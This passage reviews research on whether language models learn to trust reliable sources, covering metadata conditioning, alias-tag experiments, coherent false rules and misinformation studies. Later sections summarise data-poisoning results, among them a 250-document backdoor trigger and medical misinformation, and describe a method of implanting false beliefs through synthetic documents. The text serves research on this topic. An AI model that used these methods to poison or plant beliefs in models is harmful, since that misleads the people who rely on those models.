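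When the extra biographies supported A and B equally, the model showed almost no preference between them on people without extra biographies. As the support shifted towards A, the model increasingly favoured A's version of those people too, although it had seen the two versions once each. The model also learned which group to favour when the cue was a number instead of a name. In that experiment, every biography cited the same invented newspaper, and the groups differed only in whether the volume number was above or below 1,000.

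The researchers then tried to undo the original preference for newspaper style. It disappeared when newspapers and novels had equal support, and reversed when nine biographies supported the novel version for every one that supported the newspaper version.

These results are the best support so far for the argument from prediction, and they bear on the step that looked weakest, from prediction to belief. The test statements named no source, yet the model's answers agreed with group A, which other documents had supported. But the test statements were plain sentences, much like the unnamed biographies that had provided that support. The model may have learned only that plain sentences tend to repeat what A says. That would be enough to change its answers, and it would have changed them just as much if A had been the group that made things up.

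The experiment also provides little evidence of how the preference for newspapers arose. It shows that agreement can create, erase and reverse a preference during a short round of extra training. Pretraining on the web may have produced the original preference in the same way, or through ease of learning, and later training could override it in either case. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford to test their explanation in pretraining. Their conditions were unusually favourable. With nine-to-one support, the preference took about ten passes through the data to level off, whereas a model in pretraining sees most documents once or a few times.

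### A marker for useful text

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on invented biographies to measure how much a model can store. With enough repetition, the models stored about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, but they stored only about one bit when they saw each fact just 100 times. A model with limited storage may be unable to keep every source's version of everything, so it would do better to store what helps it predict many documents.

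The researchers then made storage harder by adding "junk" to the training text. One-eighth of the text described a limited set of people, with each fact appearing 100 times. The other seven-eighths was junk, biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that the same person would rarely appear twice. In the worst cases, the model stored only about a twentieth as much about the limited set as it had without the junk. Longer training helped, but even after each of those facts had appeared 300 times, the model stored only a third as much as a model trained without junk had after 100.

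Allen-Zhu and Li then put a special marker at the start of every useful biography. When each biography appeared 100 times in training, the marker reduced the loss from a factor of twenty to a factor of two. With 300 appearances, the model matched one trained without junk on 100 appearances. The marker was an arbitrary symbol, so the model had to learn from the text that documents carrying it were worth learning from. They compare the marker to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of each Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that models can identify domains rich in high-quality knowledge on their own.

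The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. A model can clearly learn to store more from documents with a particular cue. But the junk text was as accurate about its invented people as the useful text was about others, and the two didn't contradict each other. The useful facts differed from the junk in that they came up again, so the marker indicated frequency rather than reliability, and a site that kept repeating the same myths would also count as useful.

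Another result fits this reading. The junk did no harm when it described the same 1,000 people over and over. The damage came from facts the model would hardly ever need again. The experiment supports a mechanism that models could use to weight sources, but its sources didn't disagree with each other, so it doesn't test whether models use the mechanism that way.

### Web addresses as a training signal

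Real web pages already come with a marker, their address, but most developers discard it before training. In metadata conditioning, the model reads the address, or some other description of the document, before the text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this at a realistic scale in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

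A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after training on the same amount of text and reached 56.7% only after 240 billion tokens. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the method also helped at three other model sizes and on two other collections of text.

The model may have learned which sites to rely on. To test whether it needed the real addresses, Gao and colleagues replaced each one with a random string, so that every Wikipedia page began with the same meaningless code. The average was still 56.7%. So the model needed only a marker showing which pages belonged together, not the name "Wikipedia" or any information about its reputation.

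This fits two explanations equally well, and Gao and colleagues propose both without choosing between them. A model may discover a source's quality from its record, or, more simply, sorting documents into groups may make them easier to learn, whatever their quality. Another of their results slightly favours the simpler explanation. Short topic labels such as "technology leader biography", which don't identify a source, worked almost as well as addresses, at 56.6%.

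In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on educational web pages. With full web addresses, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels for quality or topic brought no speed-up, although one would expect a quality label to help if quality were what mattered. Adding the quality label to the address even removed the benefit of the address.

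That result looked like strong evidence against the idea that models benefit from knowing a document's quality. A few months later, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), which shares two researchers with the earlier study, found that the quality labels had been too coarse. The collection included only pages that had already scored at least 3 out of 5, so the rounded label could take just three values. *Beyond URLs* used the unrounded score instead, which separated pages at least ten times as finely. With that score, the model learned as quickly as it did with addresses, again reaching the ordinary model's 100-billion-token performance after 60 billion. The table gives the average scores on nine tests after 100 billion tokens.

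| What came before each document | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.7% |
| Rounded quality score | 46.6% |
| Unrounded quality score | 47.3% |
| Full web address | 47.7% |
| Site name only | 47.2% |
| Rest of the address only | 46.9% |
| Five meaningless symbols, the same for every document | 47.1% |

The differences are small. In the last row, the five symbols were identical for every document, so they carried no information about any of them. They still brought part of the benefit, and the model learned to use them differently for high-quality and low-quality documents. It had apparently learned something about quality from the text alone. This is the first of the three abilities, recognising quality, but it doesn't show that the model gives good documents more weight when documents disagree.

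The quality score is a limited measure of accuracy because it comes from a program that imitates another language model's ratings of how educational a page is. A clear, well-organised lesson with a wrong date could score higher than a correct but unreadable register.

Developers have since used the method to train large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a model with 11 billion active parameters, describes putting the content type, language, domain and source before each training example. According to the report, this information makes the next token easier to predict. The report presents the method as a way to learn more from the same data, not as a way to teach the model which sources to trust.

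### Why faster learning is not yet trust

In the Lyon example, knowing the kind of source lowered the model's penalty but didn't make it trust reference works. It may also help a model learn more efficiently from the rest of its training text, because the model no longer has to reconcile a satirical site's jokes with the news. A model can gain both benefits without favouring the better source when two disagree.

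Some of the improvement in prediction is even more superficial. A web page's address often contains words from its title, and Fan and colleagues attribute the faster fall in the training penalty to the model copying those words. A faster fall also didn't reliably come with higher test scores. When only "https://" came before each document, the penalty fell almost as fast as it did with the full address, but the scores didn't improve.

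Another problem is that the tests measure how many questions a model gets right on school science, common sense and similar subjects. They don't include questions for which a reliable site and an unreliable one gave conflicting answers that appeared equally often in training. A model could score higher because it had learned more facts, without ever having to choose between sources.

Limited evidence suggests that these models don't fully apply what they have learned about sources when none is named. Gao and colleagues put different web addresses before the same test questions. On a test of common sense, their model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts, and 60.9% with that of the trivia site Fact Monster. The model could evidently give better answers than it did by default. On three of the four tests, the score with no address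 was closer to the 4chan score than to the Fact Monster score.

The trivia address may have helped simply by suggesting a quiz, so the result doesn't cleanly measure trust. But it is what one would expect if the model had learned how different sites write without relying on the better ones by default. In tests by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, too, the benefit of training with addresses depended on the prompt. It raised the average score by about a point when the prompt included five worked examples, but by only 0.2 points when the model saw the question alone.

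## Does a model learn more from a source that has proved reliable?

The bridge example relied on implicit meta-learning. In an experiment released in 2023 and published in 2024, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested for it with two invented sources. One source's statements agreed with the rest of the training text, and the other's did not. The researchers then gave the model new statements from both sources, with nothing else to show which were right, and measured which source's statements it internalized more.

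### Cleopatra, Socrates, Darwin and Curie

The researchers took Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and trained it further on text about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with an alias, a random string such as "xyz", and wrote six questions about each person, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They gave most dates only as a century or decade, because the model could have identified someone from an exact birthday without relying on a source.

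The sources make short statements called definitions, each consisting of the source's tag, an alias and a real name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" amounts to "according to qwerty, xyz is Cleopatra".

In stage one, the model trains on definitions and on questions with answers. For example, one document marked with the reliable tag, "qwerty", defines xyz as Cleopatra, and another pairs the question of what xyz did with the answer "Queen". The two never appear together, so the definition can help with the question only if the model has stored it in its weights. The training text includes five of the six questions about xyz, and the researchers keep the sixth as a test. A model that has learned that xyz is Cleopatra can answer it using what it had already learned about Cleopatra.

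Definitions with the other tag are always wrong in this stage. One defines abc as Socrates, but the answers about abc describe someone else, perhaps a person who lived in the UK.

Stage two uses new people and new aliases. A definition with the reliable tag identifies bgn as Charles Darwin, and one with the unreliable tag identifies qwe as Marie Curie. The training text contains no questions about either.

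| Stage | Source | Definition | Answers in the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Reliable tag | xyz is Cleopatra | Fit Cleopatra |
| One | Unreliable tag | abc is Socrates | Don't fit Socrates |
| Two | Reliable tag | bgn is Darwin | None |
| Two | Unreliable tag | qwe is Curie | None |

Afterwards, the researchers ask all six questions about bgn and qwe. This time they count both definitions as correct, so the right answer about qwe's occupation is "Scientist". A model that ignored the tags would do equally well on both aliases.

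Stage two has no questions to answer, so treating the tags differently doesn't lower the training penalty there. The model also learned to predict both kinds of definition almost equally well, so any difference in its answers would have to come from stage one.

### A small effect and an awkward one

The researchers ran the experiment 20 times, with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people each time. In stage one, a definition from the reliable tag helped the model answer the held-out questions. The model did slightly worse with a definition from the unreliable tag than with no definition, so it had partly absorbed statements from a source that was always wrong.

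In stage two, the model answered more questions correctly about people defined with the reliable tag than about people defined with the other tag. The difference was small but statistically significant. It was wider when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, a type of question the training text didn't contain, though the model got fewer of these right overall.

As a control, stage two included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. On the naming question, the model did better for people whose definitions had this new tag than for people whose definitions had the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they cannot explain this result. If stage one had simply taught the model to trust the reliable source, definitions from an unknown source should not have led to better answers.

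Perhaps the model mainly learned to give less weight to the unreliable tag, and also gave somewhat less weight to the reliable tag because both had appeared in statements of the same form. Or stage one may have led the model to associate the reliable tag with the six original types of question, which made the tag's definitions less useful for a new type. When the researchers combined both stages into a single round of training, the model did learn more from the reliable tag than from the new one, so the anomaly depends on how the training is arranged. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model learns more from a source with a good record than from one with a bad record, but much weaker evidence that it learns more from a source with a good record than from one with no record.

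The researchers also varied how well the tags predicted which definitions were right. When each tag was right half the time, the model treated the two alike, and the difference in treatment grew as the tags became more informative. With the reliable tag right 95% of the time and the other wrong 95% of the time, the model internalized the reliable tag's occasional errors more than the unreliable tag's occasional correct definitions. It did so even though the training answers about those people contradicted the errors and matched the correct definitions.

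### Size, word order and what the model already knows

In Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at about one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This may have more to do with what the larger models know than with any skill at judging sources. A model can notice that the answers about abc don't fit Socrates only if it knows something about Socrates.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in Llama 2 7B, in the larger GPT-Neo models, and on a second set of questions, about films, books and other creative works. They list T5-3B as a replication too, but this is doubtful because its accuracy was falling during training, and they admit in the appendix that "it is not clear what is actually going on".

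Pretraining was not necessary for the effect. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on a task in which each alias stood for a number, and the model had to answer questions about whether that number was in a list. The effect was weak but clear over 50 runs. They also found it in an image-recognition network, where a pattern at the top of the picture served as the tag.

With more training questions about each alias in the number task, the model could easily reach 99% on new questions, and the definitions no longer made any difference. Similarly, a model that has read thousands of documents about Paris has little left to learn from one more source, however reliable.

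Word order mattered a great deal. The standard order was tag, alias, name, and on the naming question the effect appeared only when the name came last. This fits the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". Training on "Cleopatra is xyz" teaches a model to produce the alias from the name, but the test requires producing the name from the alias.

### How could training on a definition improve an answer?

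In stage two the model never practises answering questions about bgn, yet its answers improve. One explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of the penalty on a document is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which changing the weights would raise the penalty fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction. If the step size is η, and g_d and g_q are the gradients for a definition and a question, then training on the definition changes the penalty on the question by approximately

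−η (g_d · g_q).

The dot product g_d · g_q is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and learning the definition then also improves the answer. If the gradients are at right angles, learning the definition has almost no effect on the answer.

According to the gradient alignment hypothesis, stage one makes the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag more similar to those of the matching questions. Krasheninnikov and colleagues checked this after stage one, before the model had trained on any stage-two definition. They found that the gradients for definitions and questions about the new people were better aligned when the definition carried the reliable tag, so the model was already set up to learn more from that source.

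This result is useful, but it explains less than it seems to. Given the formula, saying that the gradients are aligned is close to saying that learning the definition helps the model answer the question, which is what needed explaining. The harder problem is why training aligns the gradients.

The researchers suggest that training in small batches may cause the tag effect. A model usually updates its weights after each batch of documents, and earlier theoretical work shows that this favours weights for which different batches give similar gradients. This tendency should weaken as batches grow. In their tests, the tag effect did fade with larger batches and effectively disappeared when the model processed nearly all the data at once. But the model also did worse on everything else, so the effect may have disappeared just because the model learned less well.

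Another measurement fits the theory less well. The theory is about how much gradients vary, which depends on the distance between them. For the new people, the distance between definition and question gradients was no smaller with the reliable tag, and may have been larger. The researchers attribute this to the reliable tag's longer gradients, which can be farther apart even when their directions are closer.

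Under the selective retrieval hypothesis, the model might store the two sources' definitions in slightly different ways during stage one and learn to draw mainly on the reliable tag's definitions when answering. It would then store new definitions with that tag in the same place as the earlier ones and use them more. This hypothesis is compatible with gradient alignment, which concerns how training produces the effect rather than how the weights hold the result.

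To test this, the researchers used a probe, a simple classifier trained to detect whether a model's internal activity contains some piece of information. They asked the model about an alias and trained the probe to tell which tag its definition had used. When the definitions followed the standard word order, the probe couldn't identify the tag or even tell whether the alias had been defined. When the alias came before the tag, the probe succeeded.

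The reversal curse offers a likely reason. In the standard order, the tag comes before the alias, so the model gets no practice at recalling the tag from the alias. The effect appears anyway, so the model probably doesn't recall who defined an alias and then use that to judge the definition. The source may have influenced how the model learned the definition without leaving a record of where it came from. Such a model would give some sources more weight but couldn't accurately report which source an answer came from.

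A failed probe is only modest evidence that information is absent, because the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. The definitions clearly left some trace, since they changed the model's answers. Still, similar probes can detect other facts about a model's training. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six groups of people with aliases, one group after another. A probe distinguished aliases in the first group from those in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not been trained on. In a version with two groups, further training taught the model itself to report an alias's group with about 80% accuracy.

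That model had kept a trace of when it learned about each alias, whereas the earlier probes found no trace of who had defined each one. The comparison isn't exact, because the later experiment had no sources and used a different model. The trace also seems to reflect both how recently and how much the model trained on a group.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also consider a more intuitive reading, in which the model learns that one tag means roughly "is" and the other "is not". They trained the original model on definitions that used those words as tags. Questions asking for names showed that it had internalized the "is" statements better, but questions about facts such as where the person had lived did not. The small effect of the random tags is less surprising given that even a tag whose meaning the model presumably knew changed only part of what it learned.

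### Two news sources that contradict each other

In the tag experiment, each alias has only one definition, so the results show how much the model learns from each source, but not which source prevails when they disagree. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Taken out of context* by inventing 60 chatbots and two news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting accounts of what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions that named no source and agreed with one of the two. For the other 20, the model saw only the conflicting accounts.

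The researchers trained the largest GPT-3 model on this text and asked it what those 20 chatbots did. The table shows the average over five training runs.

| Unsourced descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Answers that agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Both sources described every chatbot, so matching the frequency of their claims would give about 50% in every row. The model scored well above that, even when TechNews was right only three times in four. In the last row the sources were equally reliable, and the small lean towards TechNews could be chance or could come from its name, which suggests expertise in chatbots. TechNews was the better source in every other row, so its name may have helped there too, but a lean of ten points can't account for scores above 90%.

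The result closely resembles that of the newspaper experiment by Li and colleagues and has the same weakness, since the model may only have learned what unsourced descriptions usually repeat. The tag experiment is stronger on this point because a question about bgn's occupation repeats nothing from the definition except the alias, so the model has to combine the definition with what it knows about Darwin.

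Berglund and colleagues also tried a harder test, in which the model had to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described, for instance by replying in German. They call the early results inconclusive. These results may be weak evidence about how the model treats sources, because it struggled to act on descriptions of any kind. Even when sources didn't conflict, it behaved as described at most 6% of the time after training on repeated copies of each description. That rose to 17% when the researchers used 300 rewordings of each description instead.

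### Famous institutions made no difference

The closest test on realistic documents gave a less encouraging result. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they had a language model write about 40,000 supporting documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

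To test whether credibility mattered, they had the documents rewritten in several versions. One attributed the claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations. Llama adopted the false claims to the same extent in all three. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened its belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Stating the claim directly and staying consistent with the intended story mattered much more.

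If pretraining had taught Llama to learn much more from respected institutions, their names should have made some difference here. But the test may have used too many documents to detect one. Slocum and colleagues found that models typically began to adopt a false claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and that belief in the more plausible claims was already high by 10,000. With 40,000 documents all supporting the claim, a famous name may have had little room to increase belief further. Repeating the comparison with about 2,000 documents, when belief is just beginning to form, would be more informative.

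The rewriting also changed whom the documents mentioned rather than who published them. Any hoax can cite a famous university, so a model that had learned to trust a university's own website would not necessarily trust every page that names it. Unlike the random tags, the institutions built up no record of being right or wrong during the experiment.

### From random tags to real websites

Nobody appears to have repeated the tag experiment at pretraining scale, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues list reproducing it on real training data as future work. Real text differs from the text they used in several ways, most of which would probably make the effect weaker or harder to detect.

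The tags were the same six characters every time, but web pages seldom identify their source so clearly once developers have removed the URLs. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, points out that models then have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. Those features can mislead, because a careful blog can look like a newspaper and a fraudulent journal can look like a real one.

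Real sources also differ less in reliability than one that is always right and one that is always wrong. In the example of the bridge letters, if the register is right with probability r, knowing this reduces the average penalty on the year in a letter by

ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

This is 0.49 nats when the register is right 95% of the time, 0.13 at 75%, and 0.02 at 60%. The incentive to learn the difference is therefore about 25 times as strong at 95% as at 60%. Pretraining might compensate for a weak incentive with quantity, since a large website provides far more examples than the few thousand people in the experiment. But the model in the experiment went through the stage-one text 20 times, far more often than is usual in pretraining.

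Source and topic are also hard to separate on the web, because websites don't choose their subjects at random. Suppose a medical journal writes mostly about drugs, a gossip site writes mostly about celebrities, and other documents agree with the journal more often. The model could learn to learn more from the journal, or from any text about drugs. In the second case, it would also learn readily from the gossip site's occasional drug advice. Krasheninnikov and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning people to tags at random.

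There is some reason to expect models to make this mistake. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that further training could teach five language models to associate two concepts whether the link was causal or coincidental. A training run in which the journal also covered celebrities and the gossip site also covered drugs would show whether a model had learned to rely on the source or the topic.

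A web page usually names its publisher before its claims, just as the standard definitions in the word-order results put the tag before the alias. If the probe results carry over to pretraining, a model could come to learn more from good publishers without being able to recall which publisher a claim came from.

Finally, Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could support one another well enough to look reliable, so a source that repeats them could gain a good record despite being wrong.

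## What happens when false claims agree with one another?

Agreement between sources is good evidence of truth only when they are unlikely to make the same errors. Suppose two almanacs each get 20% of dates wrong, and a wrong date is equally likely to be any of ten. If they err independently, both give the right date 64% of the time and the same wrong date only 0.4% of the time. A date they agree on is therefore right 99.4% of the time. If both copied their dates from the same flawed book, a date they agree on is right only 80% of the time.

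Sources can also share an error without copying one another. Pupils in different schools who learned the same wrong rule for multiplying out brackets will get the same wrong answers. Such errors are coherent, meaning that they follow from one consistent rule and so agree with one another. A model that relies on agreement should resist scattered errors but be easily misled by coherent ones.

### One problem, two solutions

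Konstantin Krestnikov tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. The solutions have the same format and no named source, so the model can tell them apart only by their content.

In one version of the training text, the errors are random. The expression 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but a slip in the last step might give 2x + 11. In the other version, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all follow one false rule. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the same expression becomes 2x + 5.

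To see which solution a model favours, Krestnikov lists every wrong solution that the error-writing program could have produced for a problem, and calculates

aggregate share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all the wrong solutions].

Random slips can produce about twelve different wrong solutions per problem, but the training text contains only one of them. Half of the solutions in the text are correct, so a frequency-matching model gives half of the probability to the correct one. If the model has memorised the slip, it gives the other half to that wrong solution. If it hasn't, it may spread that half over all twelve, at about 4% each. In both cases, the aggregate share of the wrong solutions is exactly 50%.

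The usual pairwise test compares the correct solution with only one wrong solution and counts how often the model favours the correct one. A frequency-matching model can pass every time because 50% is more than 4%, just as Geneva beat ten different wrong cities.

| Model size (parameters) | Random errors: pairwise test | Random errors: aggregate share | Coherent errors: aggregate share |
|---|---|---|---|
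| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

For the largest of these models, the aggregate share is 9 points above chance, while the pairwise result is 37 points above chance, about four times as much. Another pairwise measure compares the probability of the correct solution with that of the one error in the training text. The correct solution's share is 77.6%, which overstates the effect threefold.

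The smaller models' low scores don't show that they preferred errors. These models also put some probability on wrong solutions that never appeared in training, which lowers their aggregate share. On a related set of problems with no errors in the training text, the smallest model scored 64.1% and the largest 99.7%.

Against coherent errors, no model favoured the correct solution. The scores are slightly under 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter, and models tend to assign more probability to shorter text. Among solutions of equal length, the correct ones scored 46.7% to 49.3%. A later run tested models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters on new problems. The correct solutions scored 54.5% to 56.8% against random errors and 49.3% to 50.7% against coherent ones.

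A plausible explanation is that the correct solutions all follow from a few rules that also help with new problems, whereas a model must memorise random errors one by one. A consistent false rule is as useful for prediction as the true one. If this explanation is right, the preference for correct answers has nothing to do with trust, since no source is involved, and it protects a model only against errors it can't predict.

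When errors are coherent, greater frequency easily leads a model to favour them. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, the smallest model favoured the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each problem has only one false solution. Random errors also became more probable as they became more numerous, but remained less probable than frequency matching would predict. With two different random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct one a probability of 44.9%, compared with 33.3% for frequency matching. With four, it gave the correct one 36.1%, compared with 20%.

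The result for coherent errors also held on ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in a set of Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and mixed the altered paragraphs with the originals in equal parts. Given pairs of true and altered versions of new paragraphs, the models favoured the true version in only 46% to 49% of pairs.

### Withdrawn claims and an exception

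An earlier version of the paper argued more boldly that models prefer whichever set of answers they can compress into the shortest description, which would make a more complicated falsehood less attractive. It relied on the pairwise test, where the smallest model's score rose from 47% to 79% when two false rules replaced one. The aggregate share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%, because the second rule had only split the probability of a wrong answer between two answers.

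A second experiment used one false rule and increased the number of constants the model had to remember to apply it. The correct solution's share against the single error in the text rose from 55.6% to 71.8%, but its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov therefore withdrew the claim that models filter out complicated falsehoods more strongly than simple ones. The latest version of the paper also withdraws the claims that coherent errors do better than the truth and that the preference for correct answers appears at every model size.

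Coherence alone doesn't guarantee that a false rule will do as well as the correct one. One coherent rule did worse, the simplest in the second experiment, which adds the same constant to the result of the first multiplication in each problem. The correct solution beat it 55.6% of the time in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest, when the solutions were the same length. This rule leaves the rest of the working correct, which may make it easier to reject, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation.

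An error's predictability seems to matter more than its complexity. In another experiment, a digit visible in the problem determined which of ten errors appeared. The correct solution's share in a 474-million-parameter model was 43.4%, compared with 54.9% when the errors were random. Its share was still 65.1% against the error that the digit selected. The model may have become less sure of the correct answer without coming to prefer the false one.

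### Misconceptions and personas

Common misconceptions are an everyday example of false claims that agree with one another. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects such as health and law, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, which makes sense if a model that imitates text better also imitates its errors better. The models tested, including GPT-3, all predate ChatGPT, so their scores are weak evidence about current chatbots.

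Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, offered a more hopeful account, proposing that a model groups authors with shared features into "personas", some more truthful than others. If encyclopaedias and science journals share a way of writing and are usually right, a model could use their shared persona to judge a claim it hasn't seen before. The model would then have learned, without labels, to weight sources by type of author.

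*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* followed up the idea in invented text with no differences of style. Each training example contains two statements, which are either both correct or both filled in at random. A model that notices that the first is false can therefore predict the second better. If a fraction ρ of the examples is truthful and there are very many possible answers, noticing this saves

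−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

nats on the second statement. The saving is 0.69 when half the examples are truthful and 0.06 when 99% are. Small models trained on such text first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true statements from false ones.

In this experiment, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often for each subject, and the false answers are scattered. If most documents gave the same false answer, the same mechanism could mark that answer as true and a correction as false. Krestnikov's coherent condition covers the missing case, in which false answers agree. An author who is always wrong in the same way is as predictable as one who is always right, so a model can learn both personas without learning which one is accurate.

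### How much false text does it take?

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a large training collection with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered collection were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they matched clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, an overview that discusses the experiment, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful answers. Such a small share of misinformation can matter because a specialised subject may take up little of the collection.

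Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to change the behaviour of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase, and no other training text taught them a different response to it. A false claim about vaccines, by contrast, would have to compete with many true ones. The experiment didn't test belief, so it doesn't show that 250 web pages could make a model believe anything, although it is sometimes read that way.

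Slocum and colleagues' estimate of 2,000 to 10,000 documents per claim is a better guide to belief, although it comes from further training of a finished model rather than from pretraining. The researchers also tried using fewer distinct documents and repeating them more often, with the total amount of training fixed. For plausible claims, this produced belief about as well, so the model evidently didn't discount repeated copies much. For the least plausible claims, using fewer distinct documents led to weaker belief.

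In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) instead varied the proportion of false text. They continued training models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, such as which animal runs fastest. Some of the text gave the correct answer (the cheetah), and the rest always gave the same wrong one (the tiger).

| False share of the further training text | Replies that gave the false answer |
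|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55% |

Another 25% to 35% of replies typically matched neither answer. Among the rest, the false answer's share was fairly close to its share of the text. The models had presumably learned most of these facts correctly in pretraining, but this protected them only modestly. A model's preference also tended to change suddenly, after hardly moving for long stretches of training.

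### How deep does a planted claim go?

A model may repeat a claim without using it for anything else, so Slocum and colleagues tested 24 planted claims in several ways, including practical tasks, indirect questions and debates with a second model that argued for the truth. Plausible false claims usually persisted across these tests. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450°F also used that temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. Longer reasoning made little difference, and larger models held the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones.

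Models held false claims less firmly when the claims contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability that the original model gave to a false claim predicted fairly well how firmly the trained model would hold it. A model's existing knowledge therefore protects it mainly against claims that conflict with much of what it has learned.

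The gravity example is also a reason to use the word "belief" carefully. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a planted belief may depend on context or be role-play, and that confirming a model holds it is as hard as finding out what an ordinary model believes.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct comparisons, the models favoured the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time, which greatly overstated how far the falsehood had spread. When a simple program chose a capital from eight cities by asking the model yes-or-no questions about groups of them, it chose the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time. That was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements.

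Direct questions can also make a correction look more successful than it is. In one set of runs, models were trained on false statements in place of the true ones, and later trained on the truth. They then gave the correct answer in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but chose the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that had never seen the false statements chose the right city 88.4% of the time after the same correction. The damage was much smaller when models had seen the false statements alongside the true ones, as they usually would on the web. Those models chose correctly 82.7% of the time after correction. Tian and Rizoiu ran this comparison on few models, so it isn't clear how general the lasting damage is.

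Their other experiment used real posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, which claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. After training on the posts, a model mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text.

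Only seven of those 15 answers gave the figure 183. Others repeated the story but reported 13, 18 or 133 arrests. When Tian and Rizoiu changed the wording and the number separately, the model learned the story from text about "arrests for arson" even when that text gave the correct figure of 24. False documents can therefore reinforce one another through a shared story even when they disagree on the details, and a count of identical false statements would miss this effect.

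### Does a warning label help?

Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every planted document saying it was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version identified exactly which parts were false, and another presented the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". These notices weakened belief in the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones. If models gave less weight to sources they recognised as unreliable, the notices should have stopped them from learning either kind of claim.

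The model could understand the warnings. When the researchers asked it directly whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the notice and concluded that the documents were false. Yet it still learned from them, which is an unusually clear case of a model recognising an unreliable source but failing to weight it accordingly.

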